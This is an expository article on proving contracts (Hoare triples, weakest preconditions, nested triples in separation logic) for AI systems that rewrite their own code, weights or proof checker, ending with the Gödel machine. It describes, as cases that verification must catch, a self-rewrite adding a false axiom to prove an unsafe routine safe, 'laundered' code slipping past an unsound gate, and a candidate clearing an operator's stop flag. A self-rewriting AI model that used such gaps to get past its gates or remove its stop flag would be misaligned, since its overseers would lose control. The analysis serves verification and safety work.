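# Preconditions and postconditions for AI systems that rewrite themselves

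## What a Hoare triple says, and what changes when a program can rewrite itself

A precondition is a condition that must hold before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition is one that must hold once the code has finished. Together they form a contract in which whoever runs the code makes sure the precondition holds and can then rely on the postcondition. In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published rules for proving that code meets such a contract, and programmers and logicians still use them in much the same form.

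These rules are hard to apply to an AI system that rewrites itself, because someone may prove a contract for one piece of code and the machine may then run another. The system may edit its own source files, retrain its neural network, or change the axioms it reasons from. Each change is called a rewrite, and the resulting system is the successor. We start with code that doesn't change, to make it easier to see exactly where the proof goes wrong.

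### The triple and its rules

A Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, is the claim that if P holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. P and Q are statements about the values of variables. For instance, the triple {x ≥ 5} x := x + 5 {x ≥ 10} covers every starting value from 5 upwards, which no amount of testing could do. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote the triple as P {Q} R, with the program in the braces, but most authors now put the braces around the conditions.

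Because of the words "and C finishes", a program that runs forever satisfies any such triple. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program terminates, so his triples express only what logicians call partial correctness. UT Austin's *Lecture 5*, a set of university teaching notes, gives the extreme case of {true} C {false}, which holds exactly when C never finishes. Total correctness adds the claim that C does finish. The difference matters in practice for a program that steers a machine, since a controller that hangs still satisfies a partial-correctness contract.

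Hoare's rule for assignment works backwards. Suppose the code is x := E, where E is some expression, and Q should hold afterwards. Whatever is going to be true of x after the assignment must already be true of E before it. So the precondition is Q with E in place of every x:

    {Q with E for x}  x := E  {Q}

To prove a triple for two commands in sequence, a prover needs a condition R that holds between them. If {P} C1 {R} and {R} C2 {Q} both hold, then {P} C1; C2 {Q} holds. The rule of consequence lets a prover replace P with any condition that implies P, and Q with any condition that Q implies.

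Most of the outside knowledge in a proof comes in through the rule of consequence, because steps like "x > 3 implies x > 2" are facts about arithmetic, not programs. A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. Apt and Olderog, in *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019), state that Hoare's rules are sound provided the facts used in the consequence steps are true.

### One routine, worked backwards

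Take a control routine of a single line, u := 2x. The input x is a sensor reading and u is the command that goes to a motor. The reading lies between 0 and 5, and the command must stay between 0 and 10:

    {0 ≤ x ≤ 5}  u := 2x  {0 ≤ u ≤ 10}

We can prove the triple by substituting 2x for u in the postcondition. This gives 0 ≤ 2x ≤ 10, and halving gives the precondition, 0 ≤ x ≤ 5. Any reading outside this range would violate the postcondition. For example, a reading of 6 would produce the command 12, and a reading of −1 would produce −2.

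The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave this backward calculation a name. Hoare's preconditions only have to be sufficient, so 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 would also have made a true triple. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, asked for the condition that is both necessary and sufficient for the code to finish with the postcondition true. This is the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that still guarantees the result, and he wrote it wp(code, postcondition). For the control routine:

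    wp(u := 2x, 0 ≤ u ≤ 10)  =  (0 ≤ 2x ≤ 10)  =  (0 ≤ x ≤ 5)

Dijkstra's rule for two consecutive lines is to compute the weakest precondition of the second and use it as the postcondition of the first. Suppose the routine corrects the sensor reading with y := x + 1 and then sets u := 2y. The weakest precondition of the second line is 0 ≤ y ≤ 5, so the weakest precondition of the pair is 0 ≤ x + 1 ≤ 5, or −1 ≤ x ≤ 4.

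*A Genetically Modified Hoare Logic* (Bernot, Comet and colleagues, 2015) states that {P} C {Q} holds exactly when P implies the weakest precondition of C for Q. We can therefore check what a program does by checking whether one formula implies another. A gate is a check that admits or refuses a proposed rewrite. Once someone has fixed the postcondition, the weakest precondition is the best test the gate could apply, because a stricter test would refuse harmless changes and a looser one would admit some that break the contract.

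Bernot and colleagues mean partial correctness, whereas Dijkstra's definition includes termination. *Partial Incorrectness Logic* (2025) distinguishes the two by name, using "weakest *liberal* precondition" for the version that also includes the states from which the program never stops. The two preconditions are the same for u := 2x, because an assignment always finishes, but they can differ for programs with loops.

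### Loops and invariants

Hoare's own worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, using whole numbers from 0 up:

    r := x;  q := 0;
    while y ≤ r do (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)

Starting from x = 17 and y = 5, the remainder r goes 17, 12, 7, 2 while the quotient q rises from 0 to 3. Backward substitution alone cannot handle this program, because the number of passes depends on the input. Hoare's solution is to find a condition that each pass keeps true, here x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds y to the product, so the sum doesn't change. When the loop ends, the condition still holds and r is smaller than y, as the definition of quotient and remainder requires.

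Such a condition is an invariant. Hoare proved this triple with the precondition "true", which means no precondition at all, and the proof is correct even for y = 0. The program then subtracts 0 forever, which partial correctness allows. Total correctness requires the precondition y > 0. Dijkstra's method for proving termination is to find a quantity, the variant function, that drops by at least 1 on every pass and cannot fall below 0. The remainder r is such a quantity when y is positive.

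Finding an invariant is the hard part. Bernot and colleagues note that finding the weakest one is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every program, and they ask the programmer to write the invariant into the code. The UT Austin notes describe tools that turn a triple into a list of purely logical questions, but a person usually has to supply the invariant for these tools too.

A long series of rewrites resembles a loop, so an invariant is a natural way to reason about it. If every permitted rewrite preserves some safety condition, the condition survives any number of rewrites. But Hoare's rule relies on one proof about the loop body for every pass. If the third pass changes the body, that proof covers only the first three passes.

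### The assumption that the text stays fixed

Hoare's paper opens with the statement that all the properties of a program can, in principle, "be found out from the text of the program itself". That is only so if the text is what the machine runs. Consider a version of the control routine with one extra line in front:

    1:  line 2 := "u := 3x"
    2:  u := 2x

Line 1 overwrites line 2. A prover who applies the rules in the ordinary way proceeds as follows. Line 1 assigns to neither x nor u, so substitution leaves the condition 0 ≤ x ≤ 5 untouched, and the condition holds after line 1 if it held before. Line 2 is the routine already proved. The rule for sequences joins them:

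    {0 ≤ x ≤ 5}  line 1; line 2  {0 ≤ u ≤ 10}

When x = 5, the machine carries out u := 3x and sends the motor the command 15. Readings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give commands of 0, 3, 6 and 9, all within bounds, so a tester who stopped at 3 would not have noticed anything wrong either.

Each step of that proof fits the pattern of its rule. The proof fails because the rule for sequences takes a triple about C2 and assumes that C2 is what runs after C1. The soundness theorem in the UT Austin notes states that if {P} C {Q} has been proved, and C takes a starting state satisfying P to some final state, then Q holds in that final state. It also assumes that the C that runs is the C in the proof. On a real machine nothing enforces this, since instructions sit in memory as data that other instructions can overwrite.

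Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007), in *Certified self-modifying code*, observed that existing verification methods, including Hoare logic and type systems, consistently assumed that code in memory is fixed. They also pointed out that much ordinary software breaks this assumption, from the loaders that start an operating system to just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program is running. Standard static analysis has a similar problem. It works on a map of the paths that control can take through a program, and *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* starts from the fact that no such map is available for code that changes as it runs. Buzzetti (2026), in *Smocq*, a student research abstract, still finds few ways to prove self-modifying programs sound, even though security-critical tools such as hot patchers, which replace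 code in running software, depend on self-modification.

Self-modifying programs can still be proved correct. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019) cites earlier work showing that one can translate a self-modifying program into an equivalent program that does not modify its own code, and Hoare's rules apply to the translated program. For an AI system that uses a neural network to write its new code, the translation would have to include the network too, so this probably shows that proof is possible in principle more than that it is practical.

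Hoare wrote that when a programmer modifies a program, it is always valid to replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. For example, u := 2x can be replaced with u := x + x, but not with u := 3x. The programmer makes this change from outside, between runs, and can redo the proof before restarting the program. A system that rewrites itself has to do that check as part of its own operation.

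### Program, weights and proof state

A self-rewriting AI system might change its program, its learned weights or its proof state, and each places different demands on the person writing the contract. The program is text in a language with proof rules, so the writer can reason about old and new code by the usual methods, provided the contract tracks which code is in force. The learned weights are the numbers that training produces in a neural network. The writer can treat a change to them as an ordinary assignment, but usually has no short formula for the behaviour that the new numbers produce. The proof state consists of the axioms, stored theorems and proof checker that the system uses to justify rewrites, so a change to it alters the means of deciding whether a contract holds.

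In the control routine, a program rewrite turns u := 2x into u := 3x. For a rewrite of weights, suppose the line reads u := w × x, where w is a learned number. Retraining changes w but leaves the program text the same. The weakest precondition is 0 ≤ w × x ≤ 10, so if retraining moves w from 2 to 3, the largest safe whole-number reading drops from 5 to 3. This substitution is easy with one weight, but with billions of weights across many layers of arithmetic, it produces a formula that nobody can read and that no known tool could be expected to handle in general.

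Rewriting the proof state can do more damage than rewriting the routine. Suppose the system leaves the routine unchanged but adds the axiom "every number lies between 0 and 10". Then 0 ≤ 3x ≤ 10 follows for any x, and by the rule of consequence the system can prove {true} u := 3x {0 ≤ u ≤ 10}. Every step of the proof follows the rules, but when x is 5 the routine still sends the motor the command 15.

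### The trusted core

The false axiom is an extreme case of a limit that all proofs share. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain premises, so it guarantees the conclusion only if those premises are true. One can prove the premises, but only from other premises, and the program that checks the proof might contain errors. At some point, people have to accept some parts of the system without a proof inside it. These parts are the trusted core, whose correctness someone assumed or proved from outside the system, and every later guarantee depends on them.

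Even the proof for u := 2x assumes ordinary arithmetic, in which doubling a positive number makes it larger. Hoare listed several ways in which computers treat a result too big to store, including wrapping around to 0. On a machine that wraps and holds only the numbers 0 to 15, doubling 8 gives 0, so the triple {x ≥ 0} u := 2x {u ≥ x} is provable in ordinary arithmetic but false on that machine. The weakest precondition of the control routine changes as well, since readings from 8 to 13 now also end with u between 0 and 10. Hoare advised writing any such machine-dependent assumption into the precondition, so that anyone who moves the program to another machine can see which parts of the proof depend on it.

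Hoare also wrote that if the program, the compiler that translates it for the machine, and the circuits that run it were all proved correct, confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". We would still have to trust the electronics, but most software requires us to trust much more.

Later work has mostly made the core smaller or moved it. Hoare had taken the rules for individual instructions as axioms. Myreen (2010), in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, proved each of them from a detailed model of an x86 processor, so a reader has to trust the model and HOL4, the program that checked the proofs. The model has to be right about details that are easy to miss, such as the processor's instruction cache, which may still hold an old instruction after a program has overwritten it in memory. Chlipala (2008), in *Modular development of certified program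 verifiers with a proof assistant*, proved the correctness of a verifier, a tool that itself proves facts about the memory safety of other programs. His result depends on what he calls "very few assumptions", among them the description of how x86 instructions act on individual bits. The proof also relies on Coq, the proof assistant that checked it.

In all of this work, the core stays fixed while people reason about the rest. A system that can rewrite its own proof checker can change part of that core. If it does, a proof that the old checker accepted is no evidence that the new one accepts only true theorems, unless the proof was about that.

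## Stating the contract when the code is part of the state

In the two-line program, ordinary Hoare logic proved something false because the condition between the lines mentioned only x and u. Line 2 had changed, but no formula in the proof described it. One way to repair the proof is to treat stored code as part of the state, alongside x and u, so that preconditions and postconditions can describe what that code does.

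### Storing code and running it later

Schwinghammer, Birkedal and colleagues (2011), in *Nested Hoare Triples and Frame Rules for Higher-Order Store*, built such a logic for a small programming language. Memory in this language is a collection of numbered cells, and a cell can hold a number or a piece of code. Quotation marks around a command turn it into a value that a program can store without running it. With mem(n) for the contents of cell n, the command

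    mem(1) := 'mem(10) := 0'

puts a piece of code in cell 1 and leaves cell 10 alone. Cell 10 becomes 0 only when a later command runs the stored code. That command is eval mem(1), which runs whatever code cell 1 holds at that moment.

The conditions on memory come from separation logic, a version of Hoare logic for programs that use pointers. The points-to assertion 1 ↦ 7 means that the memory being described consists only of cell 1, which holds 7. If the contents don't matter, we write 1 ↦ –. The separating conjunction P * Q means that memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, and that P is true of one part and Q is true of the other. So 1 ↦ 7 * 2 ↦ 7 describes two cells that both hold 7. The formula 1 ↦ – * 1 ↦ – is always false, because both parts would have to contain cell 1.

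With these symbols, the contract for the command above is:

    {1 ↦ –}  mem(1) := 'mem(10) := 0'  {1 ↦ {10 ↦ –} · {10 ↦ 0}}

The postcondition contains a nested triple, which is a Hoare triple that describes stored code and appears inside a precondition or postcondition. It has a dot where the code would normally be. The postcondition means that cell 1 holds some code which, if it runs with cell 10 available and finishes, leaves 0 in cell 10. The outer precondition doesn't mention cell 10 because storing the code requires only a place to put it.

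In earlier work by the same group, a condition could mention stored code only by giving its exact text. A proof that relied on cell 1 holding 'mem(10) := 0' would fail if someone swapped in 'mem(10) := 5 − 5', which does the same thing. A nested triple describes the code's behaviour, so the proof still holds after the swap. This builds Hoare's remark that a programmer may replace a subroutine with any other that meets the same criterion into the logic.

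Nested triples express partial correctness, so stored code that runs forever satisfies them. But in separation logic, a proof of a triple does show that the code never faults, for example by reading a cell that doesn't exist.

### A replaceable routine and two candidates

Suppose the control routine u := 2x sits in a cell r, and the system may put something else there. Its old contract becomes a description of the cell's contents. For short, call it K:

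    K  =  {0 ≤ x ≤ 5} · {0 ≤ u ≤ 10}

(In the full logic x and u would be memory cells too, but ordinary variables keep the formulas short.) A rewrite that installs new code N should then satisfy:

    {r ↦ –}  mem(r) := 'N'  {r ↦ K}

Whether this triple is true depends only on whether N satisfies K, which the weakest precondition determines. The gate should admit N if 0 ≤ x ≤ 5 implies wp(N, 0 ≤ u ≤ 10), and refuse it otherwise.

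Take u := 3x as a candidate:

    wp(u := 3x, 0 ≤ u ≤ 10)  =  (0 ≤ 3x ≤ 10)  =  (0 ≤ x ≤ 10/3)

K covers readings up to 5, which is more than 10/3. At x = 5 the candidate sends the motor 15, so the gate rejects it.

Now take u := min(3x, 10), which triples the reading but never goes above 10. The upper bound holds automatically, and only the lower one puts any demand on x:

    wp(u := min(3x, 10), 0 ≤ u ≤ 10)  =  (x ≥ 0)

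Every reading from 0 to 5 satisfies x ≥ 0, so the gate admits this candidate, even though it gives 3 instead of the old routine's 2 for a reading of 1, and 10 instead of 8 for a reading of 4. K allows this because it only bounds the command. If the motor needs exactly twice the reading, the postcondition has to be u = 2x, and then min(3x, 10) fails at x = 1 while u := x + x passes.

We can now return to the proof that went wrong. With the routine in a cell, the two-line program becomes:

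    mem(r) := 'u := 3x';   eval mem(r)

The text of these two commands never changes, so the rule for sequences is safe to use. Proving anything about eval mem(r) requires knowing what cell r holds, so the condition between the commands must state it. For the postcondition 0 ≤ u ≤ 10, the best available claim after the first command is r ↦ {0 ≤ x ≤ 10/3} · {0 ≤ u ≤ 10}. The proof therefore works only for readings up to 10/3, which are the readings for which the program stays within bounds.

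Here the person writing the proof could see the new code. In a system that rewrites itself, the new code arrives while the system is running. Suppose some generator leaves a candidate in cell c and the installation step copies it into r. The contract for that step is:

    {r ↦ – * c ↦ K}  mem(r) := mem(c)  {r ↦ K * c ↦ K}

The claim about the candidate is now in the precondition, so the gate has to establish it before the copy. The triple is true whatever cell c contains, so proving it does not show that the gate has established the claim. Schwinghammer and colleagues needed a separate rule for copying code because, in their model, the ordinary assignment rule cannot transfer a nested triple from one cell to another.

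The separating conjunction also lets a proof about two cells hold in a much larger memory. By the frame rule, if {P} C {Q} holds, then so does {P * R} C {Q * R}, for any R about other cells. Suppose cell s holds a stop flag that an operator can set. The installation step was proved without mentioning s, so it leaves s unchanged. The candidate is restricted too, because code that satisfies a contract may touch only the cells listed in its precondition and any new ones it allocates. Any other cell might be missing, and touching it would then cause a fault. So a nested triple limits what the new code can access as well as what it computes. A candidate that computed the right command but also cleared the stop flag would fail its contract unless the precondition listed s.

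### Code that calls or replaces itself

The routine so far does not use its own cell. Schwinghammer and colleagues give an example that does. An iterator sits in cell it, and runs the code in cell f as many times as the counter in cell c prescribes:

    let n = mem(c) in
      if n = 0 then skip
      else (eval mem(f);   mem(c) := n − 1;   eval mem(it))

The program contains no loop command (`skip` does nothing). It repeats through recursion through the store, meaning that its last command runs whatever code is in cell `it`, which is normally the iterator itself. That command is safe only if cell `it` holds code that meets the iterator's contract at that moment. But the contract must itself include this requirement, so writing the contract out in full would never end.

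A recursive assertion solves this by mentioning itself. Let emp mean that the piece of memory is empty, so that {emp} · {emp} describes code with no effect on memory. If f is code of that kind, the iterator's cell satisfies:

    R  =  it ↦ {c ↦ –  *  f ↦ {emp} · {emp}  *  R}
               ·
               {c ↦ 0  *  f ↦ {emp} · {emp}  *  R}

The cell `it` holds code that must start with a counter, a harmless `f`, and R true. If the code finishes, the counter is 0 and R is still true.

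A definition that refers to itself may have no solution. For example, no statement is equivalent to its own negation. Schwinghammer and colleagues therefore allow R only in protected positions, such as inside a nested triple, and prove that exactly one assertion then fits the definition. They measure the distance between two assertions as 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the level of detail up to which the two agree. Putting the assertions inside a triple halves the distance between them. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, an operation that shrinks every distance in a suitable space by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point. R is the fixed point of the operation given by its definition.

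Their general rule for eval uses such assertions. To prove that running cell e is safe, the prover takes an arbitrary piece of code k that meets the cell's specification and shows that k does what the caller needs, while cell e still holds some code that meets the same specification. The rule doesn't depend on the text of the code, so the code in e may change between calls.

A routine that can replace itself needs exactly this. We can extend the contract for cell r:

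    R  =  r ↦ {0 ≤ x ≤ 5 and R} · {0 ≤ u ≤ 10 and R}

Code that meets this contract may overwrite cell r while it runs. The code it leaves there must keep u within bounds and in turn leave code that meets the contract. If every new version satisfies R, the chain of rewrites can be any length. Unlike a proof about a fixed loop body, this invariant still applies when the code's text changes, because it describes only what the code does.

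Charlton and Reus, in *Specification patterns and proofs for recursion through the store*, applied this kind of contract to a larger program that evaluates arithmetic expressions stored as trees. Each operator node points to the procedure that evaluates it, and the program can load new procedures while running. One of them, OSCILLATE, evaluates the left branch of its node and then overwrites itself with a version that evaluates the right branch and puts the original back. A control routine built the same way could send 2x on one run and min(3x, 10) on the next. The contract R would permit this because both versions respect the bounds.

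Charlton and Reus say their contracts allow an update as long as the new code behaves the same way as the old. Behaving the same way must mean meeting the same specification, since the two versions of OSCILLATE can return different answers. They concentrate on memory safety, but their patterns can also express exact results, and they give a contract for a factorial procedure that calls itself through memory. How far a system can drift over many rewrites therefore depends on how much the specification leaves open. Under K, a series of rewrites could end with u := 10, which ignores the sensor.

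They also point out that a contract sometimes has to forbid updates explicitly. This happens when code has a weak public specification and a stronger private one, because an outside update may preserve only the public one. In our example, the public contract might be K, while a logging component privately relies on u = 2x. Another component allowed to replace the routine under K could install min(3x, 10), which would make the log wrong even though the new routine satisfies K.

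Their program also relies on a loader, a procedure that fetches code on request. The address that receives the result may hold anything before the call, but afterwards it holds the address of code that meets the required specification. The loader is therefore where a guarantee about new code first enters the system, as the gate is in a self-rewriting system. The main program requires a loader with this contract to be in memory already, so somebody has to prove separately that one is there, or trust that it is.

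These proofs can be partly automated. *Symbolic execution proofs for higher order store programs* (Reus, Charlton and Horsfall, 2015) describes a sound, semi-automated verification system for programs that store and change code at runtime.

### Frame rules that let bad code through

The iterator's contract assumed that f's code had no effect on memory. Suppose someone now uses the iterator to compute a factorial, with a new f that multiplies cell b by cell a and then lowers a by 1. If a starts at 5 and b at 1, five runs set b to 5, 20, 60, 120 and 120, ending at 5!. Each run preserves an invariant I, that b equals n!/m! when a holds m, where n is the starting value of a.

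The iterator never touches a or b, so the old proof should still apply. The ordinary frame rule isn't enough, because it adds I only to the outer precondition and postcondition. This leaves the condition on f as {emp} · {emp}, which the new f doesn't satisfy. A deep frame rule also adds I to all the nested triples, so the condition on f becomes {I} · {I}. The prover can then derive the new contract in one step, even without access to the iterator's code.

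The deep rule can be stated as an inference rule or as an axiom. The inference rule applies to a triple that someone has already proved. The axiom is the implication that any code satisfying {P} · {Q} also satisfies the extended triple. A prover can use the axiom inside another formula, on a triple that is only an assumption about unknown code. Schwinghammer and colleagues wanted the axiom but found that it makes the logic unsound.

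Their counterexample is a program that copies cell 2 into cell 3. We can think of it as an installation step, with a candidate in cell 2 and the code in service in cell 3. Cell 1 is scratch space that the code may use. Let R be the recursive assertion that cell 3 holds code that runs safely when it has cell 1 and R:

    R  =  3 ↦ {1 ↦ – * R} · {1 ↦ – * R}

The first triple in the derivation is true. If the candidate also runs safely with cell 1 and R, then copying it into cell 3 preserves R:

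    {2 ↦ {1 ↦ – * R} · {1 ↦ – * R}  *  R}
    mem(3) := mem(2)
    {2 ↦ –  *  R}

Next, the axiom lets the prover add the invariant 1 ↦ – to the contract of the candidate without adding it inside R:

    {2 ↦ {1 ↦ – * 1 ↦ – * R} · {1 ↦ – * 1 ↦ – * R}  *  1 ↦ –  *  R}
    mem(3) := mem(2)
    {2 ↦ –  *  1 ↦ –  *  R}

The candidate's own precondition now requires cell 1 twice, which is impossible, so the precondition is false. All code satisfies a triple whose precondition is false, because there is no starting state in which it could go wrong. The candidate might as well be free(−1), a command to release a cell that doesn't exist. The rule of consequence gives:

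    {2 ↦ 'free(−1)'  *  1 ↦ –  *  R}
    mem(3) := mem(2)
    {2 ↦ –  *  1 ↦ –  *  R}

R hasn't changed, so according to the postcondition, cell 3 holds code that runs safely when cell 1 is available. Cell 1 is available, so the prover can conclude that eval mem(3) is safe. But cell 3 now holds free(−1), and the program crashes.

Schwinghammer and colleagues call this the "laundering" of code. The candidate met a contract too weak to guarantee anything, and after the copy it counted as meeting the real one. The inference rule doesn't allow this, because the rule would add the invariant inside R as well. The contract of cell 3 would then also require cell 1 twice, so nobody could prove that running it was safe.

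They give another version of the counterexample in which the copying code is itself in a memory cell, and the axiom weakens that cell's contract directly. They expect this pattern to be more common in real programs. It also looks more like a self-rewriting AI system, where the installer is likely to be part of the stored code.

Some more familiar rules also fail. When combined with deep frame rules, it is unsound to infer that code satisfies {P1 and P2} · {Q1 and Q2} because it satisfies both {P1} · {Q1} and {P2} · {Q2}, unless the conditions are of a restricted kind. In this logic, a gate that has checked a candidate against two contracts separately may therefore still need to check it against the combined contract.

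In classical logic, the general form of the deep frame rule can be used to prove {true} skip {false}, which would mean that a command that does nothing never finishes. The proof starts by assuming that {true} skip {false} does not hold. The rule lets the prover add the invariant "false" throughout, which turns the assumption into the claim that {false} skip {false} does not hold. But {false} skip {false} is trivially true, so the assumption leads to a contradiction, and in classical logic it follows that {true} skip {false} holds. Schwinghammer and colleagues avoid this by using intuitionistic logic, which doesn't allow a statement to be proved by showing that its negation leads to a contradiction.

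These failures matter for a self-rewriting system because testing the gate probably wouldn't reveal them. The gate could check every step of every proof correctly and still install code that crashes, because the fault is in the rules. Schwinghammer and colleagues proved their remaining rules sound by building a mathematical model of the language and showing that each rule is true in it. Before the first rewrite, a system's designers would have to do something similar for the gate's logic.

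### Code as bytes on a real processor

In the small language, quoted code and numbers are different kinds of value. On a processor, both are bytes, and the same byte can be data at one moment and part of an instruction the next. The 2007 logic of Shao, Cai and Vaynberg works at this level, treating program code as an ordinary data structure and applying separation logic to both code and data.

As Myreen describes it, their logic allows several blocks of code for the same stretch of memory. The blocks may overlap, and any of them may be absent at a given time, but one of the blocks for an address must be in memory when execution starts there. They used the logic to certify many small programs for MIPS and 16-bit x86 processors, including some that generate code as they run, and checked the proofs in Coq. None of the programs was a full just-in-time compiler. Their results were for partial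 correctness, and they ignored the processor's instruction cache. The Coq-verified analyser in *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* later extracted memory-safety properties automatically, and its developers ran it on several of these programs.

Myreen's own logic is simpler in one respect. A triple {p} c {q} about machine code c is only an abbreviation:

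    {p} c {q}   =   {p * code c}  ∅  {q * code c}

Here ∅ means that no code is left in the middle, because the code has moved into the precondition and the postcondition. The assertion "code c" means that the instructions c are in memory. The program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, becomes an ordinary register. For example, the instruction with the one-byte encoding 93 swaps two registers, and its contract also includes the program counter going up by 1. Once the code is in the postcondition, a contract can describe an instruction that changes the code.

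Much of the work went into handling the instruction cache. In Myreen's model, the processor reads and writes data in memory but fetches instructions through the cache. Suppose the system overwrites u := 2x with u := min(3x, 10). If the old instructions are still in the cache, the processor may keep running u := 2x. This would do no harm here because both routines meet K, but it could be dangerous if the system were replacing a faulty routine.

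The model therefore distinguishes data from code. Bytes count as code only if they are executable and any cached copy is up to date. Code can always count as data, but newly written data doesn't count as code until the processor executes a suitable jump. Intel's manual tells programmers to store the new code, jump, and then execute it, but doesn't make clear which jumps are enough. Myreen assumed as little as possible, so in the model only a jump to an address held in a register can clear the cache. The model also allows the cache to drop or reload any addresses before every instruction. Real caches are more restricted, so a proof that covers every case the model allows also covers them.

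### An invariant for a compiler that overwrites code

Myreen used this logic to verify two just-in-time compilers for a small language of eight instructions, such as push, swap, subtract and jump. In both proofs an invariant, jit_inv, links the state of the source program to the state of the processor. It requires the data stack to be in memory, the machine code in memory to correspond to the source program, and the program counter to be at the matching place. The central theorem covers a single step:

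    if the source program goes from state s to state t,
    then  {jit_inv s}  ∅  {jit_inv t}

By induction, the machine code then matches any run of the source program that reaches a stop instruction. Myreen also proved that the code generator establishes jit_inv. Unlike the results of Shao and colleagues, these are total-correctness results. If the source program stops and there is enough memory for the generated code, the compiled program also stops and gives the right answer.

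One of the compilers translates the whole program before running it. The other translates only what it needs, and overwrites its own output as the program runs. Each branch in the generated code starts as a call to the code generator. When the processor reaches such a call, the generator checks a table to see whether it has already translated the target. If it hasn't, it translates the next stretch of instructions. Either way, it then overwrites the call with a direct jump to the translated code. The same source program can end up as different machine code for different inputs, because branches the program never takes keep their original calls.

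This compiler's invariant, jit_inv, allows each branch to be either a call to the code generator or a direct jump to the address in the table, because no invariant could give the exact contents of memory. It also requires the code generator to be present. Every overwrite replaces one permitted form with the other, so the invariant still holds.

The compiler that overwrites code took 2,550 lines of proof scripts, about twice the 1,231 lines for the simpler one. Both drew on about 8,200 lines from earlier projects. The simpler compiler was fast enough to be useful. A program that finds greatest common divisors took 0.128 seconds with it on the pair 2 and 200,000,000, compared with 0.127 seconds for a C program compiled with full optimisation.

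This is good evidence that people can write and prove a contract for self-modifying code on a realistic processor model. But it covers only a narrow kind of rewrite, in which Myreen knew in advance every form the new code could take and the code generator never changes. If the generator were a language model, nobody could list the possible outputs beforehand, and the invariant would have to rely on a gate that checked each one.

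Sometimes a contract needs to fix the exact bytes of a component, such as the gate. Requiring an address to hold the instruction "jump to a" does not do this, because x86 can encode the same instruction in more than one way. Jensen, Benton and Kennedy, in *High-Level Separation Logic for Low-Level Code*, note that such a contract would allow the instruction to replace itself with another encoding. A program that computed a checksum of its own code would then get a different result. They introduce a "read-only frame", which requires the underlying state to be the same at the end as at the start, though the code may change it temporarily. This frame suits a part that no rewrite should alter. A replaceable routine needs only a behavioural contract such as K.

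### Code that never finishes

A control routine usually runs inside a loop that reads the sensor, runs the code in cell r, sends u to the motor, and repeats. Each run of the routine finishes, but the loop does not. A partial-correctness triple about the loop is therefore true for any postcondition and puts no limit on what the motor receives.

Jensen and colleagues meet the same problem with machine code in general. A processor keeps running until it faults or loses power, so there is no natural moment to check a postcondition. A block of machine code may also have several entry and exit points. They therefore base their contracts on preconditions alone. A precondition P is safe for k steps if the processor, started in any state that satisfies P, runs for at least k steps without a fault. If P is safe for every k, a processor started in such a state never faults.

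Their simplest example is a single instruction at address i that jumps to address i. It loops forever and is safe. The proof is by induction on k, the number of steps. Zero steps are always safe, and one jump returns the processor to the same state with one step fewer to go.

Longer programs work the same way. A jump from address i to address a is safe for k + 1 steps if running from a is safe for k steps. The condition at a is much like a postcondition, but the contract requires only that the processor be safe from a onward if it gets there, not that it ever gets there. For a block of code that control enters at the top and leaves at the bottom, Jensen and colleagues recover the ordinary triple {P} c {Q} by defining it to mean that if it is safe to continue from the bottom in any state satisfying Q, then it is safe to start from the top in any state satisfying P. So K can still serve as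 the contract for one pass through the control routine.

This kind of safety concerns only faults, and sending 15 to the motor is not a fault on an ordinary processor. We could include the bounds by changing the model to count any command outside the range 0 to 10 as a fault. The loop would then be safe only if every command it sends is within bounds. With u := 3x in cell r, a state in which the next reading is 5 would be unsafe, even if thousands of earlier readings had caused no fault.

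A rewrite in the middle of such a loop has no final result to inspect. Running the old code is safe, both before and after the swap, only if the new code is safe to run from every state in which the old code might switch to it.

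## Choosing the precondition: when a rewrite may happen

The installation step for the control routine had one demanding precondition, that the candidate in cell c meets the contract K. A gate that checks this keeps the motor command between 0 and 10. But it would also admit a candidate that does the job worse than the old code, and it might install a good candidate while the old code is halfway through a calculation. The designer can add further conditions to prevent this:

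| The gate requires | Otherwise the system might |
|---|---|
| a proof of benefit | replace working code with something worse |
| a safe moment | switch in the middle of a task that the new code cannot finish correctly |
| enough time and memory | run out of either during the rewrite, or act on a proof that is out of date |
| authority over the part | overwrite something it should leave alone, such as the operator's stop flag |
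| a way back | be stuck with a rewrite that passed every check and still turned out badly |

Every extra condition also makes the gate refuse some rewrites that would have done no harm.

### A proof of benefit: the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The name refers to Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine starts with two programs running in parallel. One works on the machine's task and doesn't have to be good at it. The other, the proof searcher, looks for useful rewrites of the whole machine, including itself.

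The machine runs in steps from 1 to T, the end of its life. Its memory at step t is s(t), which contains the program as well as the data. The goal is to maximise a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards still to come:

    U(s, Env)  =  E[ reward(now) + … + reward(T)  |  s, Env ]

Env is the state of the environment, and E averages over whatever the machine doesn't know about how the environment will react. (Schmidhuber writes u for utility, but u is already our motor command.)

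To prove anything about U, the machine needs axioms. The hardware axioms describe how each step changes the memory. One of them might state that the instruction pointer goes up by 1 unless a certain bit signals a jump. The reward axioms define the reward value of inputs and the penalty for computation, and the environment axioms record what the designers know about how inputs depend on outputs. The machine also has axioms for arithmetic and probability, a formula for U, and a description of its memory at step 1. That description includes the text of the original program, which is possible without circularity because a program can contain a routine that prints its own text.

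Like nested triples, this approach treats code as part of the state, but it does so for the entire machine at once. The axioms are the machine's initial trusted core.

The proof searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A proof technique can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions. One appends an axiom, and another applies an inference rule to two earlier theorems. Another instruction deletes old theorems to free memory. The instruction set-switchprog sets the variable switchprog to a candidate program for carrying out the rewrite. Because no proof technique can write a theorem into the proof directly, a separate proof checker is hardly necessary.

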